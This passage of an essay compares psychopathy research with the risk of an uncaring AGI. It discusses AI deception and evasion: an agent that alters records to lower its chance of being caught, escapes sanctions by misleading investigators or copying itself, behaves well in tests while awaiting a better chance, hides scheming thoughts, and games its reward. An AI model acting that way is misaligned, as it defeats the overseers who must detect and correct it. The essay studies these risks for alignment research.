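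Selection has also had a very long time to make brain development robust, so most small changes do little harm. An engineer who leaves out a mechanism altogether, or connects it to the wrong signal, has no such protection. The rate of psychopathy in humans is therefore of little use for predicting the effects of such a mistake.

This does not necessarily favour the pessimists, because engineers can test a design before they use it and throw away the bad ones, which parents cannot do. But engineers' errors may also be more alike. If many small genetic differences affect concern for others independently, most of them cancel out in any one person. An engineer who misunderstands how sympathy works may make the same mistake in every part of the design that depends on it, and those mistakes would not cancel out.

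The designs in the table also differ from a human population. Human psychopaths grow up separately and live among a large majority of people who are not psychopaths, whereas a company might run a million copies of a single AGI. If the chance of a bad design were 10%, there would be a 10% chance that all million copies were uncaring, with no caring majority to help restrain them.

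## Following rules without empathy

Daniel, the swindler, could have stayed out of prison without caring about anyone, if he had decided that fraud was too risky and sold real shares instead. An uncaring AGI might behave well for a similar reason, if it knew the rules and had enough to lose by breaking them.

### Hitting and wearing pyjamas

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* traces the best-known test of moral knowledge to the psychologist Elliot Turiel, who began using it in the 1970s. A child hears that one pupil hit another, or that a pupil wore pyjamas to school, and says whether it was wrong. The experimenter then asks whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, or if it happened in another country. By the age of four, most children say that hitting would still be wrong, because it hurts, but that wearing pyjamas would be fine.

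In 1995 James Blair gave a version of this test to ten psychopathic and ten other offenders, all facing charges of murder or manslaughter. The other offenders answered much as ordinary adults do. The psychopaths did not distinguish the two kinds of rule, and they were less likely to mention the victim's suffering when they explained why something was wrong. Philosophers gave this small experiment great weight. In *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction*, Sackris counts 1,830 citations of it. Some philosophers concluded that psychopaths think hurting a person is no worse than double-parking, and so deserve little blame for hurting people.

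Blair's psychopaths said that nobody could permit even the conventional offences. Someone who thinks all rules are mere conventions should make the opposite mistake and say that a teacher could permit hitting. Blair suggested that, as prisoners hoping for early release, they wanted to show how seriously they took every rule. Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, points out that the answers could equally mean that psychopaths regard all rules as moral.

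In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) gave 109 offenders a list of offences and told them that exactly half would be wrong even if no rule forbade them. This made moral understanding harder to fake, because the men could not call everything wrong. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they sorted the list.

Levy objects that this changed the question. Blair's prisoners had to say what they thought was wrong, whereas these men had to predict what most people think. An anthropologist can learn which acts a tribe calls wicked without believing that any of them are. Intelligence explained 54% of the variation in the men's answers, as expected if they were working out how other people use moral words. The men who scored higher on the PCL-R items about feeling also did somewhat worse, regardless of their total score.

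Levy may be right that this is not moral knowledge, but to follow a rule, a person only needs to know it the way an anthropologist knows the rules of another culture. An AGI that had learned from human writing would have plenty of this knowledge.

### Pushing a man off a bridge

Psychologists also use dilemmas about runaway trains. Most people would flip a switch to divert a train from five people towards one, but would not push a heavy man off a bridge to stop it, although the numbers are the same. If horror at pushing the man explains the difference, psychopaths should be more willing to push.

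Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, gave 21 dilemmas of this sort to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 men with no convictions. All three groups were more willing to kill at a distance than by hand, and their answers did not differ significantly. But with only 14 psychopaths, the study could easily have missed a difference. In four of the eleven dilemmas where killing by hand would help other people, the psychopaths said yes to killing 20 to 40 percentage points more often. The dilemmas also didn't measure whether the men cared. Cima and colleagues inferred that the psychopaths didn't care from the contrast between their ordinary answers and their crimes.

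Cima's team asked the men what they would do, rather than what is acceptable. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, 102 students answered both questions. Students with more psychopathic traits, especially emotional ones, were more likely to say they would sacrifice somebody, but no more likely to call it acceptable. One would expect this of people who know a rule but do not feel bound by it.

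*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 27 samples totaling 4,376 people. Psychopathy had a correlation of 0.14 with unusual answers to moral problems, so it accounted for about 2% of the variation. The correlation was 0.18 in published studies and only 0.03 in unpublished ones. The "unusual" answers included being willing to kill one person to save five, which the study treated as a sign of poor moral judgment, although many moral philosophers would do the same.

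In a separate analysis, Marshall and colleagues looked at what people said mattered to them when judging right and wrong. Those with more psychopathic traits gave less weight to preventing harm (a correlation of −0.26) and to fairness (−0.17), but their concern for group loyalty was not significantly lower.

The dilemmas are also ambiguous, because a man who would push may want to save the five or may not much mind killing. *Psychopathy and Moral-Dilemma Judgment*, a study of 443 people, separated these motives by varying whether the harmful act does more good than harm. Someone who would kill even when it does little good is not trying to save lives. According to an extract in Ethical Psychology (2022), people with psychopathic traits differed substantially from others, mainly because they gave less weight to moral norms. The researchers presented this as evidence against a 2020 review by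 Larsen and colleagues, which had found no consistent deficit in moral judgment.

*Beyond Trolleyology* describes a further study in which researchers asked some people what they personally found acceptable and others what society would accept. Both kinds of judgment seemed to contribute to the link with psychopathy, so people with psychopathic traits may be slightly worse at knowing what others consider wrong, as well as less inclined to agree. But most evidently know the main rules well enough to follow them if they want to.

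### Partners worth keeping

Economists use a game called the prisoner's dilemma to study whether selfish people will cooperate. In one version, two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, he gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, a selfish player should always defect.

Repeating the game changes this. Suppose the partner cooperates until the other player defects, then defects in every later round. If there is an 80% chance of another round each time, a player who always cooperates can expect a total of 15 points, and one who always defects can expect 9. If the chance is 20%, cooperating brings 3.75 points and defecting brings 5.25. With these payoffs, a player who cares nothing for his partner should cooperate whenever the chance of another round is above 50%.

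People with psychopathic traits do not always sustain cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In 2007 James Rilling and colleagues scanned the brains of 30 volunteers while they played the game. Those with more psychopathic traits, particularly the men, defected more and were less likely to keep cooperating once both players had started to. Their partners also more often responded to their cooperation by defecting. But in 2008 Andreas Mokros and colleagues reported that psychopathic offenders cooperated less than a comparison group and earned more. Defecting can pay well even in a repeated game if the partner is slow to retaliate.

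Matthew Gervais and colleagues (2013) made the setting more realistic by letting students talk to each other before telling them that they would play a single round. Students high in callous and manipulative traits defected mainly on partners who had interrupted them a lot and on those they had found no reason to expect to meet again. This looks prudent, because it spares people who might be useful later, but it may not have been deliberate. The students may simply have liked some partners more than others.

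If the prudent interpretation is right, a callous person treats others well only while they are useful. An AGI that needed people to run its power stations and repair its computers would have the same reason to cooperate with them, but would lose that reason once machines could do the work.

### Rewards at Mendota

The Mendota Juvenile Treatment Center in Wisconsin takes boys whom ordinary juvenile prisons cannot control. Punishment had often made these boys more defiant, which led to more punishment. The staff instead rated the boys' behaviour frequently, and a boy who behaved well could earn extra privileges by the next day. This approach suits people who learn little from punishment but still want rewards.

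In 2006 Michael Caldwell and colleagues compared 56 boys from the Mendota programme with 85 from ordinary institutions, all with high scores on a youth version of Hare's checklist. Over the next two years, the boys from ordinary institutions were more than twice as likely to commit a violent offence in the community. The researchers had not assigned the boys at random, though they tried to correct for this statistically. Mendota also provided much more therapy than an ordinary institution, so the rewards may not explain all of the difference.

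The improvement lasted after the boys went home, where nobody was handing out privileges. They may have formed better habits, found that ordinary life had its own rewards, or become attached to someone on the staff. The reoffending figures cannot show which. The difference would be important for an AGI, because a habit or an attachment might survive a change of circumstances, whereas an agent that had only learned which behavior was rewarded would reconsider when other behavior brought greater rewards.

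### Reasons in place of shared feeling

Some people may follow moral rules without being moved by empathy or self-interest, as the philosopher Jeanette Kennett argued in "Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency" (2002). A long tradition going back to David Hume bases morality on sympathy, and psychopaths seem to confirm it, since they lack both. Kennett replied that autistic people also have difficulty with empathy, yet many are highly conscientious. They may use explicit principles to work out what they owe to others, and may be upset to learn that they have unknowingly hurt someone. She concluded, in the spirit of Immanuel Kant, that moral agency depends on a concern to act on good reasons. On this view, psychopaths act immorally because they do not take reasons seriously, which would also explain their imprudence.

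Critics doubt that autistic people lack the relevant kind of empathy. The autistic boys whom Jones and colleagues tested cared about a victim as much as other boys did, and Blair found in 1996 that autistic children could tell moral rules from conventional ones. If the critics are right, autistic people may reach morality through concern for others, using reasoning to get the information that other people get from a face.

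The philosopher Victoria McGeer replied differently, arguing that devotion to principle is itself a passion. She suggested that some autistic people have a strong emotional need for order, and that this need gives moral rules their force. But a need for order does not guarantee kindness, since it could support a cruel rule just as firmly.

Kennett's examples show that people who lack one route to concern for others may have another. Similarly, an AGI might not need to share human feelings if something else led it to treat human welfare as a reason to act. But her argument doesn't show that intelligence alone would be enough, and the existence of psychopaths with normal intelligence suggests that it isn't.

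### A gain of 10 and a penalty of 100

Without any such concern, an agent has to rely on the consequences for itself. Suppose a fraud would bring it a gain of 10, and getting caught would cost it 100. Its expected profit is:

profit = 10 − (100 × chance of getting caught)

| Chance of getting caught | Expected penalty | Expected profit | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | −10 | Stays honest |
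| 10% | 10 | 0 | Does not mind either way |
| 5% | 5 | 5 | Commits the fraud |
| 1% | 1 | 9 | Commits the fraud |

Human psychopaths are often too impulsive to do this arithmetic. A careful agent would do it and would also look for ways to lower the chance of being caught. Suppose that chance is 20%, but the agent can reduce it to 5% by altering some records, at a loss of 2. The fraud and the cover-up together are then worth 10 − 2 − 5 = 3, so the agent does both, and the penalty meant to prevent the fraud has led to a second offence.

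Heavier penalties help only up to a point. With a 5% chance of being caught, a penalty of 300 would deter the agent again, because the expected penalty would be 15. But if the agent could reduce that chance to 1%, the expected penalty would be only 3. Heavier penalties also give any agent that does offend more reason to hide it. Reducing the chance of being caught from 5% to 1% lowers the expected penalty by 4 when the penalty is 100, and by 12 when it is 300.

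Now suppose the agent cares about the victim and minds the victim's loss as much as losing 15 itself. The fraud is then worth −5 even if there is no chance of getting caught. Unlike deterrence, concern for the victim counts against an offence even if nobody will find out about it.

### Sanctions for AI systems

In *'Hard AI Crime': The Deterrence Turn* (2024), the legal scholars Elina Nerantzi and Giovanni Sartor propose deterring AI systems directly. They imagine a trading system that manipulates a market although its designers did their best to prevent it. No human is guilty, and blaming the machine makes little sense. They suggest setting blame aside and borrowing from the economic theory of crime, which treats offenders as people who weigh gains against penalties. Few people are really like that, but an AI system that maximises a reward may be. Nerantzi and Sartor call such a system *machina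 economica* and argue that sanctions could deter it because it would weigh them against its gains.

This proposal is quite promising for a trading system. A stock exchange keeps its own record of every order, so the system has little control over its chance of getting caught, and the sanction can take away whatever its makers have trained it to pursue. The proposal is much weaker for an agent that can alter the records, mislead the investigators or copy itself elsewhere. It fails altogether if the offence would leave nobody able to impose the penalty. Engineers could protect the records by keeping them on hardware that the agent cannot reach, but they would have to foresee its methods, and an AGI might think of some that they had not.

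### Byrnes's argument with himself

In the fraud calculation, concern counts against fraud by a fixed amount, whatever the chance of getting caught. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes debates with himself, as a pessimist and an optimist, whether human decency works this way.

The pessimist thinks much of what looks like conscience is fear of exposure. Byrnes pictures the shame of being caught in a lie because being caught is at least slightly plausible. A superintelligence could devise lies so safe that exposure would be unthinkable, and then nothing would hold it back from lying. If it wanted people's admiration, it could get more by brainwashing them than by earning it. The pessimist adds that people with unchecked power over others tend to behave badly.

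The optimist answers that people can want to be admirable in the eyes of Jesus or a cartoon character, neither of whom they could brainwash. He also points to Byrnes's own honesty. Byrnes worries about being caught in lies that the other person would hardly mind, yet he will happily annoy somebody by disagreeing in public if he is sure he is right. If he simply feared disapproval, the disagreement should worry him more than the lies. The optimist concludes that Byrnes takes pride in being honest and would be ashamed to fail at it even in private.

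The pessimist finally argues that such pride may fade unless real people occasionally reinforce it. The optimist suggests that this may depend on an adjustable feature of the human brain, which engineers could set differently in an AGI. Neither has much evidence, since Byrnes's introspection concerns one unusually scrupulous person and even the most powerful dictator has had to worry about other people.

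Byrnes concludes that some motives would survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if they develop in the right way. He compares two men who become proud wine experts, one because the people he admires are impressed by wine expertise and the other because he loves drinking wine. An AGI that learned honesty in the first way would get approval whenever it seemed honest, and Byrnes expects that seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest. He has more hope for the second way. An AGI that innately disliked being confused and enjoyed understanding things might come to take pride in getting things right and telling people the truth. He admits that the plan is convoluted, and he is still unsure how a private pleasure would become a source of pride.

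## Detecting psychopathy from interviews and behaviour

A prisoner who wants parole has good reason to seem sorry, whether or not he is. Psychologists who assess psychopathy therefore face a problem like the one Byrnes expects with an AGI, for which seeming honest may be easier than being honest. They deal with it mainly by checking what people say against what they have done.

### The interview and the file

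An assessor using the PCL-R usually talks to the person for an hour or two about school, work, relationships and crimes, and reads any police, court and prison records. The items cover the person's whole life, so a few weeks of good behaviour before the interview should make little difference.

Suppose Daniel, the swindler, tells his assessor that he thinks every day about the woman who lost her house. But his prison file contains a letter offering her shares in a new company. The assessor gives him 2 points for lack of remorse, and the lie counts towards the item on pathological lying. Even a dishonest interview is therefore useful if the file exposes the lies.

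A person who is charming and lies well may lower his own score if the assessor doesn't have a good file. *Reliability and Validity of the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised in the Assessment of Risk* (Olver, Stockdale and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of jail detainees in which men with more Factor 1 traits were better at hiding their antisocial behaviour from assessors. It also cites a 2008 meta-analysis in which scores from files alone predicted antisocial behaviour slightly better (Cohen's *d* of 0.60) than scores from files and interviews together (0.52).

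Interviews still have some value. Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training for Field Reliability Challenges* describes a comparison between graduate students, who scored offenders from files, and experienced clinicians, who also interviewed them. The clinicians' scores were less consistent but predicted violence better. Files also have an unfair advantage in these comparisons because they mostly cover past crimes. Past crimes predict future ones but reveal much less about whether an offender cares about anyone.

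### First impressions and questionnaires

Strangers can detect some psychopathic traits within seconds. In 2009 Katherine Fowler, Scott Lilienfeld and Christopher Patrick took clips of 5, 10 or 20 seconds from interviews with 96 maximum-security prisoners and played them to 40 untrained raters. The raters' guesses correlated moderately with the prisoners' scores on established measures of psychopathy, especially for interpersonal traits, and were no more accurate for longer clips.

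This suggests that glibness and dominance show in a person's manner, but indifference may not. Assessors also rely partly on how a man comes across in an interview, so they and the raters may have made some of the same mistakes.

Questionnaires can be useful even for studying people who lie, because many people admit to callous attitudes when nothing depends on the answer. A 2013 meta-analysis by James Ray and colleagues found that people with higher scores on psychopathy questionnaires scored slightly lower, on average, on scales designed to detect faking good. This doesn't show that the answers were honest, since a callous man who lied throughout would score low for psychopathy and high for faking good, which fits the same pattern. Questionnaires record what people are willing to say about themselves, and a parole applicant is willing to say much less than an anonymous volunteer.

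### Agreement between assessors

If two assessors give the same man very different scores, at least one of them is wrong. Researchers measure agreement with a number that is 1 when all the variation in scores comes from differences between the people assessed, and lower when some of it comes from the assessors. The typical error in a score is then:

typical error = spread of scores × √(1 − agreement)

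The checklist's manual gives an agreement of 0.86 for male prisoners. *Statement of Concerned Experts on the Use of the Hare Psychopathy Checklist-Revised* (DeMatteo, Hart and colleagues, 2020) reports only 0.58 in 29 American cases where two experts had assessed the same man for a hearing on whether to detain him as a sexually violent predator. Olver and colleagues pooled 15 studies of assessments in real cases and found an agreement of 0.70, with higher agreement in Canada (0.83) than in the United States (0.65). The next table shows what these figures mean for somebody whose score should be 25, assuming that scores have a spread (standard deviation) of 8 points and errors follow a bell curve.

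| Source of the scores | Agreement | Typical error | Chance of scoring 30 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research, from the manual | 0.86 | 3.0 points | 5% |
| Real cases, pooled | 0.70 | 4.4 points | 13% |
| American detention hearings | 0.58 | 5.2 points | 17% |
| Belgian prison and hospital | 0.42 | 6.1 points | 21% |

Training seems to make assessors' scores more consistent. In one set of Texas cases, about 32% of the variation in scores came from differences between assessors, but Olver and colleagues report that the figure was 20% among assessors who had taken a formal course.

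### Experts and the side that hires them

The table treats errors as random, but in court they tend to favour the side that hired the expert. DeMatteo and colleagues describe 23 Texas cases in which each side hired its own expert. In 14 of them the two scores differed by more than six points, and each time the higher score came from the expert hired by the state, which wanted to keep the man locked up.

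Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) wanted to rule out the possibility that lawyers had simply chosen experts whose views suited them. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, they paid 108 psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files, after telling some that they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the experts came for free training and returned three weeks later for what they thought was a real job. A retired lawyer spent about 15 minutes with them, posing as a lawyer for one side or the other. Only four experts guessed that it was an experiment.

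On the three main cases, the prosecution's experts gave PCL-R scores about three points higher on average than the defence's experts. Across all possible pairings of a prosecution expert with a defence expert, the prosecution's score was more than six points higher in 29% of pairs, whereas ordinary error would produce such a gap in fewer than 3%. When the researchers later showed the experts these results, most thought that other kinds of expert were the biased ones.

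These experts never met the offenders, so the offenders could not have charmed them. Checking a subject's story against the records helps protect an assessor from being deceived, but it doesn't correct for the assessor's own wish to help a client. The drift was smaller on the Static-99, a risk scale that requires less judgment. Olver and colleagues also mention a Canadian study that found no drift, perhaps because courts had appointed many of the experts.

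### Predicting violence and the death penalty

PCL-R scores predict crime moderately well. Olver and colleagues cite an estimate that between 38% and 50% of people who score 25 will reoffend. Factor 2 usually predicts crime better than Factor 1, so a man's past behaviour is a better guide than how cold he seems. In their own analysis of 385 men in a maximum-security prison, Factor 1 predicted disciplinary reports and Factor 2 did not. But they had already adjusted for earlier violence and childhood conduct problems, which are a large part of what Factor 2 measures.

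In 2020 there was a public dispute about whether the checklist is accurate enough to use in death penalty cases. An American jury in a capital case usually chooses between execution and life in prison, and in some states it may consider whether the defendant will be dangerous. Since a defendant sentenced to life is unlikely to get out, the question is mostly whether he will hurt somebody in prison. DeMatteo and twelve other specialists argued that the PCL-R cannot predict this accurately enough, and that calling a defendant a psychopath may make jurors more willing to sentence him to death. They cited a meta-analysis in which scores correlated at only 0.17 with physical violence in institutions.

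Olver and colleagues, including Robert Hare, replied that this was a selective reading. (Their article discloses that Hare receives royalties from the checklist.) They estimated that 0.17 corresponds to a gap of almost three points between men who commit violence and men who do not, and pointed out that other risk scales do no better. They also objected that the category of "serious" violence was too narrow because it might exclude taking a hostage or setting fire to a cell. Each side defended its position again in *Death Is Different* (2020) and *The PCL-R and Capital Sentencing*.

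The two sides largely agree on the numbers but disagree about what they justify. Rare events are harder to predict than a correlation suggests. Olver and colleagues cite a study in which 2.4% of convicted killers in Texas prisons seriously injured someone over about two years. At that rate, 24 of 1,000 such men would seriously injure someone. Suppose those 24 score, on average, half a standard deviation higher than the rest, a larger gap than Olver and colleagues estimated. A cut-off that flags a fifth of the other 976 men will flag about 195 of them, along with 9 of the 24. Only about 4% of the flagged men will then seriously injure anyone.

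The share would be higher over a whole life sentence, or with a broader definition of violence. Even so, DeMatteo and colleagues have the better argument about executions. If other scales are equally weak, that is a reason to distrust them too. The PCL-R could still help a prison decide which prisoners to watch more closely, because a mistake there does much less harm.

### Winning early release

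Some evidence suggests that psychopaths can talk their way out of prison. Porter, ten Brinke and Wilson (2009), in *Crime Profiles and Conditional Release Performance of Psychopathic and Non-Psychopathic Sexual Offenders*, studied the files of 310 male prisoners in Canada. Those high in psychopathy were about 2.5 times as likely as the others to get conditional release, despite longer criminal histories and a high rate of reoffending.

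Porter and colleagues had predicted this result because they expected psychopathic men to perform convincingly at parole hearings, but they worked from files and did not watch the hearings. Men who go in and out of prison may also come up for release more often, which would give them more chances to succeed. If psychopathic men do win release by performing well, that is worrying, because parole boards normally have a prisoner's record and his persuasiveness can apparently still outweigh it.

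### Good behaviour in treatment

Seto and Barbaree (1999), in *Psychopathy, treatment behavior, and sex offender recidivism*, seemed to have found another kind of deception, in which psychopaths learned to behave as their therapists wanted. They rated how well 283 sex offenders had behaved in a treatment programme, including the quality of their homework and how motivated they seemed. Over an average of 32 months after release, the men who had behaved better committed more serious new offences. Those who also had high psychopathy scores did worst.

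A longer follow-up did not confirm this finding. Barbaree (2005), in *Psychopathy, treatment behavior, and recidivism*, checked the same men against more complete records from a national police database. Psychopathy still predicted serious reoffending, but behaviour in treatment did not, whether or not the man was psychopathic. The better records reduced the differences between groups, while the extra time did not explain the change. In Langton, Barbaree and colleagues (2006), *Sex offenders' response to treatment and its association with recidivism*, high scorers who responded badly to treatment committed new sexual offences sooner, the opposite of the original finding. This result disappeared when the researchers excluded men who had dropped out.

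The 1999 study is a poor analogy for an AI system that fakes its way through training. Its history is more useful as a warning that incomplete records can create a pattern that looks like deception.

### The programme at Oak Ridge

The best-known evidence that treatment makes psychopaths worse comes from Oak Ridge, a maximum-security hospital in Penetanguishene, Ontario. Rice, Harris and Cormier (1992), in *Evaluation of a Maximum Security Therapeutic Community for Psychopaths*, compared 176 men who had spent at least two years in its therapeutic community with similar offenders, most of whom had gone to prison instead. Skeem, Monahan and Mulvey (2002), in *Psychopathy, Treatment Involvement, and Subsequent Violence Among Civil Psychiatric Patients*, give the proportions who committed another violent offence over about ten years:

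| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopaths | 77% | 55% |
| Others | 22% | 39% |

The programme was very different from ordinary therapy. Patients could not leave it and largely ran it themselves. Staff gave them LSD and alcohol to break down their defences. Groups of naked men spent up to two weeks in a sealed room called the "total encounter capsule", which had feeding tubes in the walls. Psychopaths also spent more time than the others in seclusion and in a disciplinary programme, so they may have had more punishment and less treatment. These conditions cast doubt on the popular explanation that therapy taught the psychopaths to understand other people's feelings and so to exploit them better.

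Twenty-eight former patients later sued two of the psychiatrists and the Ontario government over these and other methods. The judge reviewed the methods in *Barker v. Barker* (Morgan, 2020). He found the defendants liable and ruled that degrading the patients "was part of the design", according to northeastNOW's *Psychiatrists, Ontario government liable for horrific patient abuse* (2020). An appeal court largely upheld his findings, as McKiernan (2022) reports in *Court of Appeal decision ‘monumental victory’ for psychiatric patients*.

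Later evidence is more encouraging. Skeem and colleagues followed 871 psychiatric patients living in the community, 72 of whom were psychopathic. With enough treatment, the psychopathic patients seemed as likely as the others to become less violent. The study did not assign patients to treatment at random, but the boys at Mendota, whose staff relied on rewards, also did better than similar boys elsewhere. Larsen (2019), in *Psychopathy Treatment and the Stigma of Yesterday's Research*, argues that the belief that psychopaths are untreatable rests largely on unscientific conclusions, and he seems to be right about this. However, the studies mostly counted offences, and a drop in violence doesn't prove that someone has come to care more about others.

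### Testing an AGI

A criminal record is hard to fake because other people wrote it over many years, often when the person did not know that anyone would use it to judge him. A new AGI would have no such record. Its makers would supply most of the information about its past conduct, and much of that conduct would have taken place in tests. They could build up a history by giving it small responsibilities before large ones, but an agent waiting for a better opportunity would do well in all the small ones. Each new version might also differ enough from the last to make the old record unreliable.

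Examiners could also run many copies of an AGI, none of which remembered the other tests, and change one detail at a time to see what altered its behaviour. If the AGI would cheat in one situation out of every thousand, 3,000 independent tests would have a 95% chance of catching it at least once. A parole board can't test a prisoner this way, because it sees him once and he remembers what he told it.

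That calculation fails if the AGI cheats only when it is confident that nobody is testing it, because 3,000 tests might then reveal no more than one would. Developers have already reported in system cards, the documents they publish about new models, that the models sometimes recognise tests.

Examiners could also inspect an AGI's internal computations. Each measurement in a brain scan combines signals from hundreds of thousands of neurons, whereas the developers of an AI system can record every number it computes. If they could identify the part of an AGI that represented somebody's suffering, they could check whether that part influenced its choice of plan or only its prediction of what the person would do next. An influence on the choice of plan would be much better evidence of concern than a kind answer. But researchers cannot yet reliably infer a system's motives from these numbers.

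None of these advantages would make the examiners impartial. The scores of Murrie's experts shifted toward the side that hired them after fifteen minutes with a lawyer and the promise of a few hundred dollars. When people test an AGI for the company that built it, their careers and fortunes might depend on the result. A regulator could reduce this pressure by choosing the examiners itself and having some of them score the test records without knowing whose system produced them.

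## Which errors in copying social instincts would produce a psychopath-like AGI

Engineers who copy the human social instincts badly could produce several kinds of dangerous AGI. One is an AGI that does not care about people, which is the fault that people who make the AI argument expect. Others are an AGI that forces happiness on people and one that works only for applause. Examiners can only test for faults that somebody has thought of, and a test for indifference might miss these other two.

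### Why Byrnes expects ruthlessness

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes explains why he expects ruthlessness, even though he calls it a very specific and strange thing to expect. He does not claim that it is the true nature of intelligence.

Byrnes argues that a powerful AI could not found companies and run them for years, or invent new sciences, by luck, because almost every sequence of actions would fail. He thinks there are only two realistic explanations for how it would find the rare sequences that work. The AI may imitate skilled people, which he believes is how language models get nearly all their abilities. Or it may have a future outcome as its goal and search for actions that would bring it about.

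Byrnes's next premise is that search is ruthless unless something opposes it. A planning program picks whichever plan scores highest, so cruelty counts against a plan only if it lowers the score. As evidence, he cites the experience of programmers who built reinforcement learning agents before language models became dominant, and a 2020 article by the AI company DeepMind on "specification gaming", in which programs score well in ways their designers did not intend. In one of DeepMind's examples, a simulated robot was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, but it earned points for the height of the red block's underside, so it turned the red block over instead. An agent that earns points when a human is happy might similarly drug the human.

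People also search for ways to get what they want, but their social instincts make many cruel plans unattractive. Programmers do not yet know how to write an equivalent. Byrnes concludes that a powerful AGI will be ruthless "by default", meaning until somebody invents the missing technique.

One way to avoid the problem is to rely on imitation, since an AI that imitates ordinary people will also copy much of their decency. Byrnes responds with a thought experiment in which millions of language models are sealed inside a simulated world for the equivalent of thousands of years. To invent writing, science and industry without outside help, as humans did starting from the Stone Age, the models would have to keep deciding which of their own new ideas were worth learning. Mistakes would accumulate unless something checked those ideas against results. Byrnes argues that such a check amounts to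 a goal, and that the more the models learned from it, the less the human writing they started with would influence them.

Many of Byrnes's readers rejected this step. One thought it more likely than not that such AIs would stay nice, because developers could keep training their character while they learned, and because the AIs could judge new ideas by the values they already had, as people do. Another pointed out that developers rely more and more on reinforcement learning, so a claim that imitation supplies nearly all of a model's abilities may soon be out of date. Byrnes has said he would definitely feel confused if a company dropped imitation altogether, used reinforcement learning alone, and got an AI that was not psychopathic.

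A different objection is that human decency needs no special explanation, because people who seemed like bad allies lost friends and mates. On this view, people are so good at reading one another that the easiest way to seem decent was to be decent. Developers could select AI systems in the same way, and they can see everything a system does. Byrnes replied that a clever enough ruthless agent can imitate any kindness that benefits it, so this selection would not favour real kindness over the imitation. He thinks evolution produced real kindness partly because our ancestors were not clever enough to plan so well. He also thinks that looking inside the system would not solve the problem. Developers who found it scheming could train it again and get the same result, or penalise those thoughts and so teach it to hide them.

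Byrnes's reply is strongest when the agent is already clever at the start of selection. If developers shaped an agent's motives while it was still too simple to fake kindness, they might get real kindness, but they would then have to worry about whether it lasted.

Even engineers who knew which social instincts they wanted to copy would probably copy them only in part, as Byrnes expects. This limits the case for the AGI's safety. If the AGI were within the human range in every respect, people could predict its behaviour from how humans behave. But it might have ten times as many simulated neurons as would fit in a skull, and no childhood. Its makers would therefore need a detailed theory of how instincts and experience combine to produce a person's morals, and no such theory exists.

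### Six ways to get it wrong

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes proposes that a single brain circuit produces both compassion and spite. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he attributes Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward to this hypothetical circuit, which he suggests can be set to "friend" or "enemy". The "enemy" setting reverses both drives, so that we enjoy the enemy's suffering and like to provoke him.

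Byrnes does not list the possible copying errors in one place, but his essays suggest these:

| What goes wrong | What the AGI would probably do | Does it resemble a psychopath? |
|---|---|---|
| Both drives are missing | Understand people and use them | Yes |
| Sympathy without approval | Make people feel good whether or not they agree | No |
| Approval without sympathy | Seek admiration by the easiest means | Partly |
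| Wrong boundary on who counts | Be kind to some people and indifferent to others | Only to those left out |
| Reversed sign | Want people to suffer | No, a sadist |
| Right drives, inhuman upbringing | Unknown | Unknown |

The AGI in the AI argument has neither drive. It is also the easiest kind to build, since the programmers only have to leave both drives out. But programmers who did that would hardly have copied the social instincts at all, so this error better describes a company that never tried to copy them than one that tried and narrowly failed.

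An AGI with sympathy but no Approval Reward could also go badly wrong. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes imagines an AGI that straps everybody to tables on heroin drips, because it wants people to feel pleasure and does not care that they object. Sympathy gives people a weaker motive of the same kind, such as a reason to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward usually stops them, because it leads people to respect each other's wishes and to take pride in doing so.

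Sympathy can also lead an agent to ignore suffering. If another person's pain is unpleasant, the easiest remedy is often not to notice it, so people think about something else or persuade themselves that the victims of some policy are doing fine. Byrnes suggests that people do this less than they otherwise would partly because they enjoy imagining others admiring their compassion. An AGI with sympathy but without that motive might arrange never to find out what happened to the people its factories displaced.

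An AGI with a drive for approval but no sympathy would resemble the more grandiose psychopaths. It might brainwash its admirers, as Byrnes's pessimist feared. Even if it earned their admiration honestly, it would be only as good as they were. Byrnes thinks the norms people absorb this way can be totally arbitrary, so someone whose friends all approved of genocide would probably approve of it too. A commenter on *Social drives 2*, his essay about approval, argued that the drive can keep a norm going but that some other motive must have started it. Engineers would have one advantage over parents because they could choose whom the AGI admired, for example with software that recognises particular faces.

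The boundary is easy to get wrong because, on Byrnes's account, the brain's innate test for a fellow human is crude. It responds to things like faces, gaits and voices, and people learn the rest from experience. He describes several ways a person can fail to sympathize with someone who is suffering. The person may not be paying attention, may see a deformity instead of a face, may regard the sufferer as an enemy or as unimportant, or may believe that the sufferer is all right. An engineer would have to decide how far to copy each of these failures.

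An AGI with only a partial copy of human social instincts might fail in ways that people do not. Byrnes points out that people dread a spider they know is in the room even when they cannot see it. Genes can build a detector for the sight of a spider but not for the knowledge that one is behind the sofa, so the brain must extend the reaction from things seen to things merely thought about. Sympathy has to be extended in the same way. An AGI with a good detector for crying faces, but without this extension, might be gentle with everyone it met and unmoved by a famine it had only read about.

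Reversing the sign would be a much smaller programming error but a much more harmful one, because a cruel AGI, unlike an indifferent one, has a reason to keep its victims alive and suffering. Byrnes would fix the setting permanently at "friend", which seems sensible. His one worry is that an AGI that feels no spite might not be able to simulate the feelings of spiteful people, in which case it might need a small amount of spite.

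We don't know how an AGI with the right drives but an upbringing unlike a human's would turn out, though it would not necessarily turn out badly. Byrnes takes humans as evidence that an agent can be both capable and kind, but admits that they don't conclusively prove an AGI can be, since kindness may depend on a human childhood.

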